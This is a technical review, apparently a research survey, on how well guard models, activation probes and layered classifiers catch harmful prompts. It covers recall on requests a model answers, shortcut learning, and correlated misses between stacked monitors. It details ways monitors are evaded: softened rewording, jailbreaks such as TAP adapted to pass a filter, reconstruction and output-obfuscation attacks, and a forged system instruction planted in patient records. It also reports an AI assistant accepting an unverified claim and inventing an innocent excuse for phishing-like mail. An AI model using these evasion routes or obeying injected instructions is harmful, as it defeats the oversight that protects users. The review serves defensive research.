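Tests of guard models usually report recall on a set of harmful prompts and count every prompt equally. But flagging a prompt prevents no harmful answer if the protected model would have refused it anyway. Karne therefore calculated recall separately for the prompts the model answered and those it refused.

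The requests came from three public collections. Karne kept the original wording of each and had a language model write two other versions, so that every request existed at three levels of explicitness:

- **Indirect** wording implies the aim, sometimes through a hypothetical question or a pretext.
- **Direct** wording states the aim plainly and neutrally.
- **Blunt** wording states the aim outright, in charged language.

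A harmless gardening question could go from "How might someone end up with fewer weeds?" to "How do I remove weeds?" to "Tell me how to kill every last weed."

Two judge models checked that the three versions asked for the same thing, and two people reviewed a sample of 100 requests. One reviewer found the intent to be the same in 97% of the sample and the other in 100%. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit 88% and 83% of the time, but they often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Comparisons between the indirect version and the other two are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the direct and blunt versions.

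Karne sent each version to Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a version as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. Of the 647 requests, Gemma answered 12 when they were worded bluntly, 71 when worded directly and 340 when worded indirectly.

A model might answer a softer request because its content is milder, so Karne graded the answers against the original request. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. For 297 of these (86%), two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer. The two human reviewers read a sample of 200 answers and rated at least 97% of them harmful.

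### What the monitors caught

Four of the monitors were guard models that read only the prompt. The other three read Gemma's activations: a linear probe, an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table shows the results for indirect wording.

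| Monitor | AUROC, all requests | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. About 85% of Llama Guard 3's flags in this test were on requests that Gemma refused. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntly worded requests, but Gemma answered only 12 of those. Llama Guard 3 would therefore have high recall on a collection of mostly blunt requests, but that recall would be a poor measure of how many harmful answers it could prevent.

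AUROC can stay high while recall is low because, at a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor flags only requests that score higher than about 99% of harmless prompts. Suppose every harmful request scores above 9,700 of 10,000 harmless prompts and below the other 300. The AUROC is 0.97, but the monitor catches none of the harmful requests, because flagging any of them would also flag those 300 harmless prompts, and the threshold allows only 100 false alarms.

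The linear probe missed 270 of the 344 requests in Karne that the model answered only when they were worded more softly. It missed 107 when Karne allowed ten times as many false alarms. The AUROCs in the table also include refused requests, which were easier for the monitors to recognise.

Even at a 10% false-positive rate, the four guard models still missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average. Every monitor also still flagged a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones.

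The smallest gap in the table, for gpt-oss-safeguard, is not very reliable. The monitor's scores are so close to the maximum that, at this threshold, its verdict changed between runs for 17% to 25% of requests. Karne used a majority vote over three runs to reduce the noise. When requests were worded directly, the monitor caught 78% of refused requests and 39% of answered ones.

The refused requests could also have been more severe than the answered ones, since Gemma might answer the mildest requests and the monitors might reasonably flag the worst. Karne split the results into eight categories of harm, and in every category the guard models' combined recall was higher on refused requests. Severity could still vary within a category, but it can't explain why flag rates fell when Karne softened the wording of the same requests.

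The pattern also appeared with a second model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The best guard model missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. But all the requests were single messages in English, and a request counted as answered even if seven of the eight responses were refusals.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

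One might have expected monitors that read activations to do better on answered requests, because a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model answered tended to resemble other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed text that opens the model's turn, they tended to resemble requests the model accepted.

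*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also describes an experiment that changed the model's activations directly. The researchers added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations in the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Pushing them in the refusal direction usually left it at "No", even though the same push made the model refuse ordinary harmless requests. One reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the two directions differ more strongly than it supports the claim that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

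Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard on the harmfulness signal. It reads the hidden state h at the last token of the instruction and calculates

score = average over layers of [ cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless) ],

where each μ is the average hidden state of a set of example prompts. A positive score means that the prompt is closer to the harmful examples. On jailbreaks that had used persuasion to fool Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

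Karne's results suggest that the harmfulness signal is much less dependable when the wording changes. Among indirectly worded requests, the signal averaged 3.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts for those Gemma refused, but only 1.2 for those it answered, which is below the 2.1 threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. Gemma refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one, and the signal was an average of 3.8 standard deviations lower for the softer version.

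Harmfulness and refusal can be separate signals and still fall together when the wording softens. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, separated them by looking at prompts on which two models disagreed. If a model's score reflects its own decision, it should be higher for the prompts that this model refused. They measured this with

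Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1,

where π_AB is the AUROC with which model A's score identifies A's own refusals among the disputed prompts, and π_BA is the same for model B. If both models have the same score for every prompt, Π is 0.

With Latent Guard's formula, Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply, which supports Zhao and colleagues' distinction. The earlier signal was independent of the model's decision, but it was not a good detector. On 2,248 reworded prompts, Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.65 across 15 models. A classifier based only on which words and word pairs appeared scored 0.75 after training on the same number of examples.

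Reading the activations just before the reply worked better, but mainly because they reflected the model's refusal. It flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused but 18% of those it answered, compared with 19% of the answered prompts for Llama Guard 3. These figures are weaker evidence about harmful answers than Karne's, because Mishra and colleagues counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as an answer. When they audited 135 such responses to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help.

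The two studies also differ on which monitor is better. Llama Guard 3 outperformed Latent Guard on all 15 of Mishra and colleagues' models, but caught far fewer of the answered requests in Karne's study. This may be because the studies set their thresholds on different harmless prompts. Karne used ordinary conversations, while Mishra and colleagues used harmless requests with alarming words or jailbreak-style framing, which may be harder for Latent Guard.

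Different jailbreaks also suppress different signals. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. DAN, which gives the model a persona, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. PAIR, which rewrites the request, lowered the harmfulness signal. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, lowered both. A monitor that reads harmfulness from the prompt would therefore be more likely to catch DAN than the other two.

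Once the model began writing its answer, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. A detector that reads activations during the response may therefore catch some attacks that look harmless in the prompt, but only after the model has started to answer.

### Safety concern in a medical model

A small study of medical requests found an internal sign of harm even when the model answered. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) gave 20 unsafe clinical requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 harmless clinical questions to Gemma-3-27B. A second model translated the activations at each token into a short plain-language description, and a judge model labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or a refusal.

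Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and answered six. While it was reading, safety concern appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it refused, all six it answered, and none of the harmless questions. The concern therefore helped identify unsafe requests but didn't show which ones Gemma would refuse. Signs of refusal mostly appeared later, during the response, when they were present for all 14 refused requests and none of the six answered ones.

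This is more encouraging for monitors than Karne's result, because a monitor that looked for safety concern could have caught the requests that Gemma answered. But these requests were openly unsafe, whereas most of the requests Gemma answered in Karne's test were indirect. Six answered requests are also too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. Twenty harmless questions are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a monitor that wrongly flagged 10% of such questions would have about a 12% chance of flagging none of the 20.

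Hauke and colleagues also used the method to look for prompt injections, this time translating the activations for each token of the answer. In one test, the model had a hidden instruction to favour two particular drugs while making its advice look neutral. They tried it on 50 patient records in two forms.

| Form of the hidden instruction | Answers recommending the target drug | Flagged from activations | Flagged from the answer |
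|---|---|---|---|
| Note written as a style guide | 35 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Forged system instruction | 50 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The forged instruction worked every time, yet both monitors missed it in most or all cases. The style guide was easier to detect, partly because the model often mentioned an "institutional prescribing note" in its answer. The forged instruction produced answers that looked like ordinary medical advice.

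### Explicitness as a shortcut

Karne suspected that the monitors were treating blunt language as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne changed the activations inside Qwen3Guard without changing the text of the request. The first step was to find the average difference between the blunt and indirect versions of the same request:

d = average of ( h_blunt − h_indirect ).

Karne calculated this from half of the requests and added it to the activations of indirect requests from the other half, using only those that Gemma had answered. With α as the strength of the push, the new activations were

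h′ = h + α × d.

At α = 1, the push equals the average change from indirect to blunt wording. The table shows the percentage of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged.

| Direction of the push | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect to blunt | 26% | 91% | 100% |
| Indirect to blunt, with the harmfulness direction removed | 26% | 57% | 85% |
| Indirect to blunt, calculated from harmless requests | 26% | 70% | 96% |
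| Random | 26% | 28% | 26% |

The third row is the strongest evidence for a shortcut. Karne calculated that direction from harmless requests in three wordings, so it could not have come from differences in harmful content. Adding it still made the guard flag almost everything.

The second row is less conclusive because a model may represent harmfulness in several directions, and Karne removed only one. The test also used only harmful requests. Pushing harmless requests in the same direction would show whether blunt language alone triggers a flag or only amplifies signs of harm that the guard has already detected.

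### Retraining a guard to ignore wording

Karne then tried to remove the shortcut by retraining Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests. He tested it on the remaining 197, including 105 that Gemma had answered in indirect wording. He set a new threshold for each retrained guard so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

The first two columns of results below cover these 105 requests and harmless prompts rewritten indirectly. The third covers harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The last gives the average recall on 24 other collections of harmful prompts.

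| Training examples | Answered requests flagged | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Alarming harmless prompts flagged | Recall on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
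| As above, plus harmless requests with alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

In the second and third rows, the guard was also trained on ordinary harmless prompts that had not been rewritten. Because only the harmful requests came in indirect wording, the guard learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm and flagged 16.1% of indirect harmless prompts. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings mostly removed this problem while keeping recall on answered requests at 89%.

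The 89% may partly reflect the guard recognising the rewriter's style, because the rewritten training and test requests came from the same process. Style can't explain all of it, since the harmless prompts went through the same rewriting and the guard flagged only 1.1% of them. Recall on other collections rose by just 11 percentage points, so an operator should expect a smaller improvement on requests written by other people.

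The guard also flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts with alarming words, up from 0.4%. This could be a serious nuisance for a programming assistant whose users often ask about killing processes. In the last row, Karne added examples of such prompts and a penalty for changing the guard's original verdicts on harmless text. Together, these changes roughly halved the false-positive rate, but they also reduced recall on persuasive harmful prompts from 36% to 23%, which was still above the original 8%.

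Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to resemble harmful requests, to the training data in the fourth row. This is a common remedy for false alarms, but recall on other collections fell back to 44%, wiping out the improvement. OR-Bench prompts often approach a sensitive subject indirectly, as do many persuasive attacks, so the guard probably learned to treat that style as safe even when the request was harmful.

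The same training, on harmful and harmless requests in three wordings, had similar effects on Llama Guard 3. Its recall on answered requests rose from 5% to about 90%, but it then flagged 29.6% of the harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

### What attackers write in practice

Real attackers often do not need an elaborate jailbreak. In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* described logs of people using AI tools for hacking, fraud and security research. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. Users mostly just claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

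Some users said they owned the target or called the work a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report security flaws. Others called it a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking exercise on systems set up for that purpose. One group split an operation among more than a dozen agents and described the tasks in neutral language. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

A single unverified claim could also reverse a model's judgement. In one log, an AI assistant described a bulk e-mail plan as "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up with the sender. The user then said the recipients were former members of the user's own service. The assistant accepted this and made up an innocent explanation for why the files had other companies' names.

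Users who claimed to have permission did not always get help. Some models required written authorisation or a link to a bug bounty programme before testing a company's systems. In another case, a model objected to building tools for flooding websites with traffic only after it had provided the basic software. One user responded to a refusal by switching to a model without safeguards.

These logs are weak evidence of how often attackers use simple claims, because Cisco Talos gives no overall percentages. The attackers also exposed the logs online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). More careful attackers are less likely to expose their logs and may use better disguises.

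The logs still show why monitors can struggle with such requests. Cisco Talos also found what appeared to be a legitimate researcher working for a real bug bounty programme, with a list of the systems the programme allowed people to test. An attacker could write the same list to claim permission falsely. That would be adversarial pressure, but a monitor might find nothing in the text to distinguish it from a true claim.

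Some attempts were easier to recognise. One user saved an instruction in the assistant's memory to act "without ethical refusals, robotic warnings, or questioning their intentions". A monitor could flag that wording, but only if it read the saved memory as well as the latest message.

### Misuse without manipulation

One objection to judging pressure monitors by these results is that a user who openly asks for something harmful, such as dangerous instructions, is misusing the model rather than trying to trick it. On this view, a monitor designed to detect tricks makes no mistake by ignoring the request. Roesch similarly argued that Snort had done its job by reporting attacks that could not succeed.

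Karne's results do not directly test attack detectors, because the guard models and probes in that study check for harmful requests, whether or not the user tries to manipulate the model. The four guard models missed between 27% and 65% of the 71 direct requests that Gemma answered. A detector that checks only for manipulation would have even less evidence to use when a harmful request is direct.

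The line between misuse and manipulation is often unclear. Karne's indirect requests could include a hypothetical question or a pretext. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that labels jailbreak strategies, one of which is presenting a harmful request as hypothetical. By that definition, some of Karne's indirect requests are attacks, even though they look much milder than a typical jailbreak.

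A developer can avoid settling this by training a monitor to label what the user wants separately from how the user asks for it. The monitor would label a plain request for dangerous instructions as harmful but not manipulative, and a harmless question in jailbreak language as manipulative but not harmful. An operator who wants to prevent harmful answers needs the label for what the user wants.

Karne's experiments suggest that the training data for the harm label should include both harmful and harmless requests in every style, whether blunt, indirect, fictional or technical, so that the monitor doesn't learn to detect style instead of harm.

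The developer should then measure recall on the requests that the protected model answers. The developer has to repeat this for each model, since Gemma and Qwen answered different numbers of the same requests. But the training data should still include harmful requests that the model currently refuses, because a small change in wording can get the model to answer them.

Better training examples won't help when the evidence of harm is outside the prompt. The guard model in *GLiGuard* missed some requests that were harmful only in the context of an earlier conversation it could not read. Splitting a task across several sessions can also hide its purpose, although Anthropic groups flags by organisation, which may help reveal it. If a request is harmful only because the user lacks permission, a monitor needs a way to check for it, such as a record of which systems the user is allowed to test.

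## How much do input and output monitors add to each other?

An operator can check each request before the model answers and each response before the user sees it. Adding a second monitor helps only with what the first one misses, so its value depends on how much their misses overlap. If a flag from either monitor is enough to raise an alarm, the combined system also has the false alarms of both.

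In published tests, a second monitor has often stopped more than half of the attacks that the first one missed. The gains are most convincing when the monitors use different evidence, such as the prompt and the agent's actions, and least convincing when both read the same prompt and the operator cannot accept more false alarms.

### How overlapping misses add up

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, they both miss 1% of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between. With p₁ and p₂ as the two miss rates and ρ as the correlation between the misses,

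P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) ).

If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the pair misses 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%, of attacks. That is over four times the 1% expected if the misses were independent, but less than half of what either monitor misses alone.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often monitors that approve or block an agent's actions miss the same ones. The test included 560 actions that a monitor should block, such as deleting a production database. Two judge models each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, a correlation of about 0.43.

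One of these judges did much better when paired with a set of 174 fixed text patterns. The patterns alone missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions. The pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Pattern matching doesn't use a language model, so it probably doesn't share the judges' errors of interpretation.

The patterns have a different weakness because they only catch what someone thought to write down. On a separate collection of actions, many involving cloud accounts and software deployment, they missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones. Yang also didn't test attackers who adapt, and someone who knew the patterns could write an action that matches none of them.

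Improving one monitor doesn't always improve the pair. When Yang added patterns for cloud systems, the miss rate of the patterns alone fell from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new patterns caught none of the dangerous actions that any group of three judges had missed.

### The same filter on prompts and responses

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten jailbreak methods on seven models, using 417 harmful requests. They ran six filters, five of which checked both the prompt and the response. The table shows the results for Llama Guard protecting Mistral-7B, an open-weight model.

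| Attack | Worked without a filter | Prompts flagged | Responses flagged | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 52% | 90% | 37% | 10% |
| TAP (repeated rewriting by a language model) | 98% | 87% | 69% | 8% |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting inside another task) | 85% | 85% | 87% | 7% |
| CodeChameleon (request encrypted in code) | 42% | 43% | 74% | 20% |
| DrAttack (request split into pieces) | 67% | 58% | 31% | 26% |

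Checking responses helped most against CodeChameleon. The prompt check alone let 57% of these attacks through, and adding the response check reduced that to 20%. CodeChameleon encrypts the request, which can make it hard to recognise even when the answer is in plain language. Against DeepInception, checking responses caught nothing that the prompt check had missed.

Llama Guard flagged 74% of the responses to CodeChameleon, but the judge model classified only 42% as harmful. At least 32% of the responses were therefore flagged even though the judge model did not classify them as harmful.

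The last column includes attacks that failed, so it isn't an attack success rate either. For ReNeLLM, the prompt check missed about 15% of all attacks (10% that worked and 5% that failed). 7% passed both checks, and failed attacks could make up as much as 5 points of that, so between 2% and 7% of all attempts worked without being detected. Malinin and Gales proposed this measure, the joint success rate, for image classifiers.

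The prompt check also caught a larger share of the ReNeLLM attacks that worked (88%) than of those that failed (69%). This may be because ReNeLLM's rewriting sometimes loses the harmful request, which would make the prompt look safer and the attack fail. Karne found the opposite pattern with softened wording.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak method they tested can be detected by at least one filter. But an operator would have to know in advance which filter to use, or run all of them and accept all their false alarms. Meta's Prompt Guard, one of the six filters, flagged almost every attack, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in a separate test. Blocking a request whenever any filter flagged it would therefore have blocked all of those harmless prompts.

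The other five filters flagged between 5% and 14% of the harmless prompts. Together they would have flagged between 14%, if their false alarms overlapped completely, and 43%, if they never overlapped. The harmless prompts, such as a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, were deliberately close to harmful ones, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

Most of the attacks in this study weren't designed to avoid the filters. In a smaller test, Xin and colleagues changed TAP so that it kept rewriting a prompt until the response also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Without a filter, TAP succeeded 97.6% of the time. The filter reduced this to 28.4% for the standard attack but only to 88.3% for the adapted one. The adapted attack needed an average of 3.4 rounds of rewriting instead of 2.0.

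### Different filters at each stage

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) combined different defences before and after the model. It tested five attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and allowed each type of attack a fixed number of attempts, up to 80 per harmful goal. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The table gives the average reduction in attack success and, for three other models, the average drop in the quality of answers to ordinary questions.

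| Monitors | What they check | Reduction in attack success | Drop in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard and a 20-billion-parameter guard model | Prompts | 82.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard | Responses | 83.7% | 7.4% |
| All four | Prompts and responses | 94.6% | 7.8% |
| Prompt Guard, the 20-billion-parameter guard and WildGuard | Prompts | 94.2% | 9.9% |

Using both stages left 5.4% of the original attack success, compared with about 17% for either stage alone. If the two stages had missed attacks independently, about 2.9% would have remained. That prediction is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks and models.

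The last row suggests that much of the gain came from adding another guard, whether it checked prompts or responses. Adding WildGuard to the prompt checks worked almost as well as adding two monitors that checked responses. The main advantage of the response checks was that they reduced answer quality less.

Luo and Han then repeated the test on two newer small models. On GPT-5.4-mini, the four monitors reduced attack success by 92.3% and rejected 8.0% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Prompt Guard and WildGuard, checking only prompts, reduced attack success by 90.4% and rejected 1.2% of those harmless prompts. The difference in attack reduction was larger on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where the four monitors reduced attack success by 96.1% and the two prompt monitors by 84.8%.

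These figures don't show whether checking responses was worth the extra false alarms. The two prompt monitors might have caught just as many attacks on their own if their thresholds had been lowered until they rejected the same share of the harmless prompts, about 8%.

### An input detector and a check on the agent's actions

LlamaFirewall pairs a pressure monitor with an outcome monitor. Prompt Guard 2 looks for attacks in the text the agent receives, and AlignmentCheck checks the agent's reasoning for signs that it has abandoned the user's goal. A third component, CodeShield, looks for security flaws in code the agent writes.

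In the agent simulation AgentDojo, 17.6% of attacks succeeded without protection. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports that Prompt Guard 2 alone reduced this to 7.5%, and *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that the full system reduced it to 1.7%. Prompt Guard 2 therefore stopped 57% of the attacks that would have worked, and the additional checks stopped about 77% of the rest.

That is a large gain for a second layer, and it is consistent with the two main components examining different things. In a separate test on private data, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 2.5%. If it had caught 83% of the attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed on AgentDojo, the overall attack success rate would have been 1.3%, close to the actual result.

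False alarms add up over a long task, as they do over a long conversation. If the 2.5% false alarm rate applied independently to each action, a harmless task with 20 actions would have about a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

### Reading the response together with the prompt

A prompt and a response can each look harmless while the exchange as a whole is harmful. Anthropic found this weakness in Constitutional Classifiers, a system it built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generated the system's training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

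The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Further testing revealed two ways to bypass it.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through something innocent, such as a codebase, and tells the model to assemble the question and answer it. The prompt classifier then receives what looks like ordinary code. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker tells the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the response classifier receives what looks like cooking advice.

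An attacker can use both tricks at once. If both classifiers then return "safe", no rule for combining their verdicts can recover the missing information. To catch the attack, a monitor has to match the "flavorings" in the answer to the chemicals in the question.

Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking the exchange as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. Many reconstruction attacks become visible while the model is writing because it starts putting the pieces together.

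Anthropic paid people to attack several versions of the system. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about such weapons. The table gives compute relative to a rebuilt version of the system with separate classifiers, so that version's refusal rate differs from the original's.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
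|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the separate classifiers. But two vulnerabilities are very few, and if the systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

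Pooling the results for the three systems that read the whole exchange gives stronger evidence. Attackers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts against these systems, again less than half the rate for separate classifiers. Some of that difference could come from the protected models, the questions and the rewards for attackers, which also changed between tests.

Attacks that disguise the question and answer can also make the answer worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The wide gap between the two attacks suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that does less damage.

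### Using a cheap monitor first

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers. Anthropic reduced the compute needed with a cascade, in which a lightweight monitor checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a monitor that uses more compute.

In the first cascade, a small classifier sent about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, partly because it ran on a newer, more efficient model.

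The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations. It works in three steps:

1. The probe scores every exchange as Claude writes its answer.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate exchange classifier scores the exchange too.
3. The system combines the scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

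In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which ended on January 1, 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier for a second check. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, which would be blocked. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The classifier checks only what the probe flags, so the probe's threshold has to be low enough to flag nearly everything harmful, even if most of what it flags is harmless.

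The probe also improved the final decision. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested combinations of monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with every combination set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's stopped more attacks than either alone. Averaging two classifiers of different sizes helped much less.

The likely reason is that the probe and the classifier made different mistakes. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of the two classifiers, even though all three were trained on similar data. The weights were chosen on the test data, which usually inflates results, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

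These figures describe the system in January 2026, before Anthropic added self-assessment.

### Layers that add nothing

Several monitors in a stack can be useless against a particular attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model that is easy to jailbreak. Their main attack searched for combinations of fluent sentences that would get past each safeguard.

The attack succeeded 74% of the time without protection and 3% of the time against a guard model that checked both prompts and responses. A safeguard that altered copies of the prompt and took a vote reduced success to 65%. The other five safeguards, including a perplexity-style filter and two probes, made no clear difference.

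Pairing two of the weaker safeguards did not help. In all four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked directly, the attack succeeded at least as often against the pair as against its stronger member alone. Combining all six safeguards other than the guard model lowered the attack's success rate to 57%, from 65% against the best of the six alone. The rate expected from the results for each safeguard separately was 47%, so the combination achieved less than half of the expected improvement.

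The separate results were misleading because the attacker could search for a different prompt against each safeguard. Two safeguards may both fail on a request for malware, but on different prompts, and each might have caught the prompt that got past the other. An operator therefore has to test the safeguards on the same prompts and then let an attacker target the whole system.

Even on the same prompts, correlation can be hard to interpret. The filter and one of the probes had a correlation of 1.0 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so their results were identical to having no safeguard. Without that detail, the correlation would suggest a serious shared weakness.

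Some harmful requests are also easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard is in place. To measure this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times on the unprotected model. The requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the others, with an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had failures correlated clearly above that level, so the experiment gives no reason to attribute the overlap in their failures to a flaw in how the safeguards work.

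Stacking the safeguards had a much larger effect on harmless requests. Without safeguards, Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, at least one caused a refusal on 60 of the prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused.

The extra refusals came from interactions between safeguards. One added a safety reminder to the system prompt, and another altered the user's prompt before the model read it, so together they changed the model's behaviour in ways that neither did alone. Monitors that only read text and return a verdict should be less prone to such interactions. The results come mostly from one old model, and the guard model's effectiveness depended on the attack. When another language model rewrote the prompts, 19% of attacks succeeded against the guard model.

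### Sharing a limit on false alarms

A fair test of adding a second monitor keeps the total number of false alarms the same. Karne ran this test on the 344 harmful requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The test covered all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, and a pair flagged a request if either monitor did.

When each monitor was set to a 1% false-positive rate, the best pair was WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 108 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that same 1.8% rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so most of the pair's improvement came from allowing more false alarms.

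Karne then raised the thresholds so that each pair flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts in total. The best pair now missed 163 requests, slightly more than the best single monitor. All seven monitors together missed 184.

Overlapping misses explain only part of this result. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 238 of the 344 requests and WildGuard missed 221. If those misses were independent, the pair would miss

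344 × (238 / 344) × (221 / 344) ≈ 153.

This is no better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone at 1%. Each monitor lost so much recall at the stricter threshold that even independent misses could do no more than make up the loss. The same happened with other pairs. Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 216 of the same requests, exactly as many as independence predicted, but the pair still did much worse than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

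The difference between 153 and 163 misses is small. The 95% interval for the best pair runs from 145 to 180, and gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts vary between runs, so Karne also reports 162 misses for it at the same 1% rate. The results indicate that pairing these monitors gained little or nothing, but they don't show that it made detection worse.

How the monitors are combined also matters. When Karne averaged the two monitors' rankings of each request, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed only 133. With averaging, two moderately high scores can add up to a flag, whereas neither would trigger one under the either-flags rule. But this pair was the only one of the 21 that beat the best single monitor. Averaging made every pair that included Llama Guard 3 worse, because Llama Guard 3's rankings were poor.

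Karne tested only monitors that read the request, so the result doesn't show that a response monitor would add little. All seven monitors had to detect harm from the same softened wording. A response monitor would also read Gemma's answers, which included harmful content for most of these requests.

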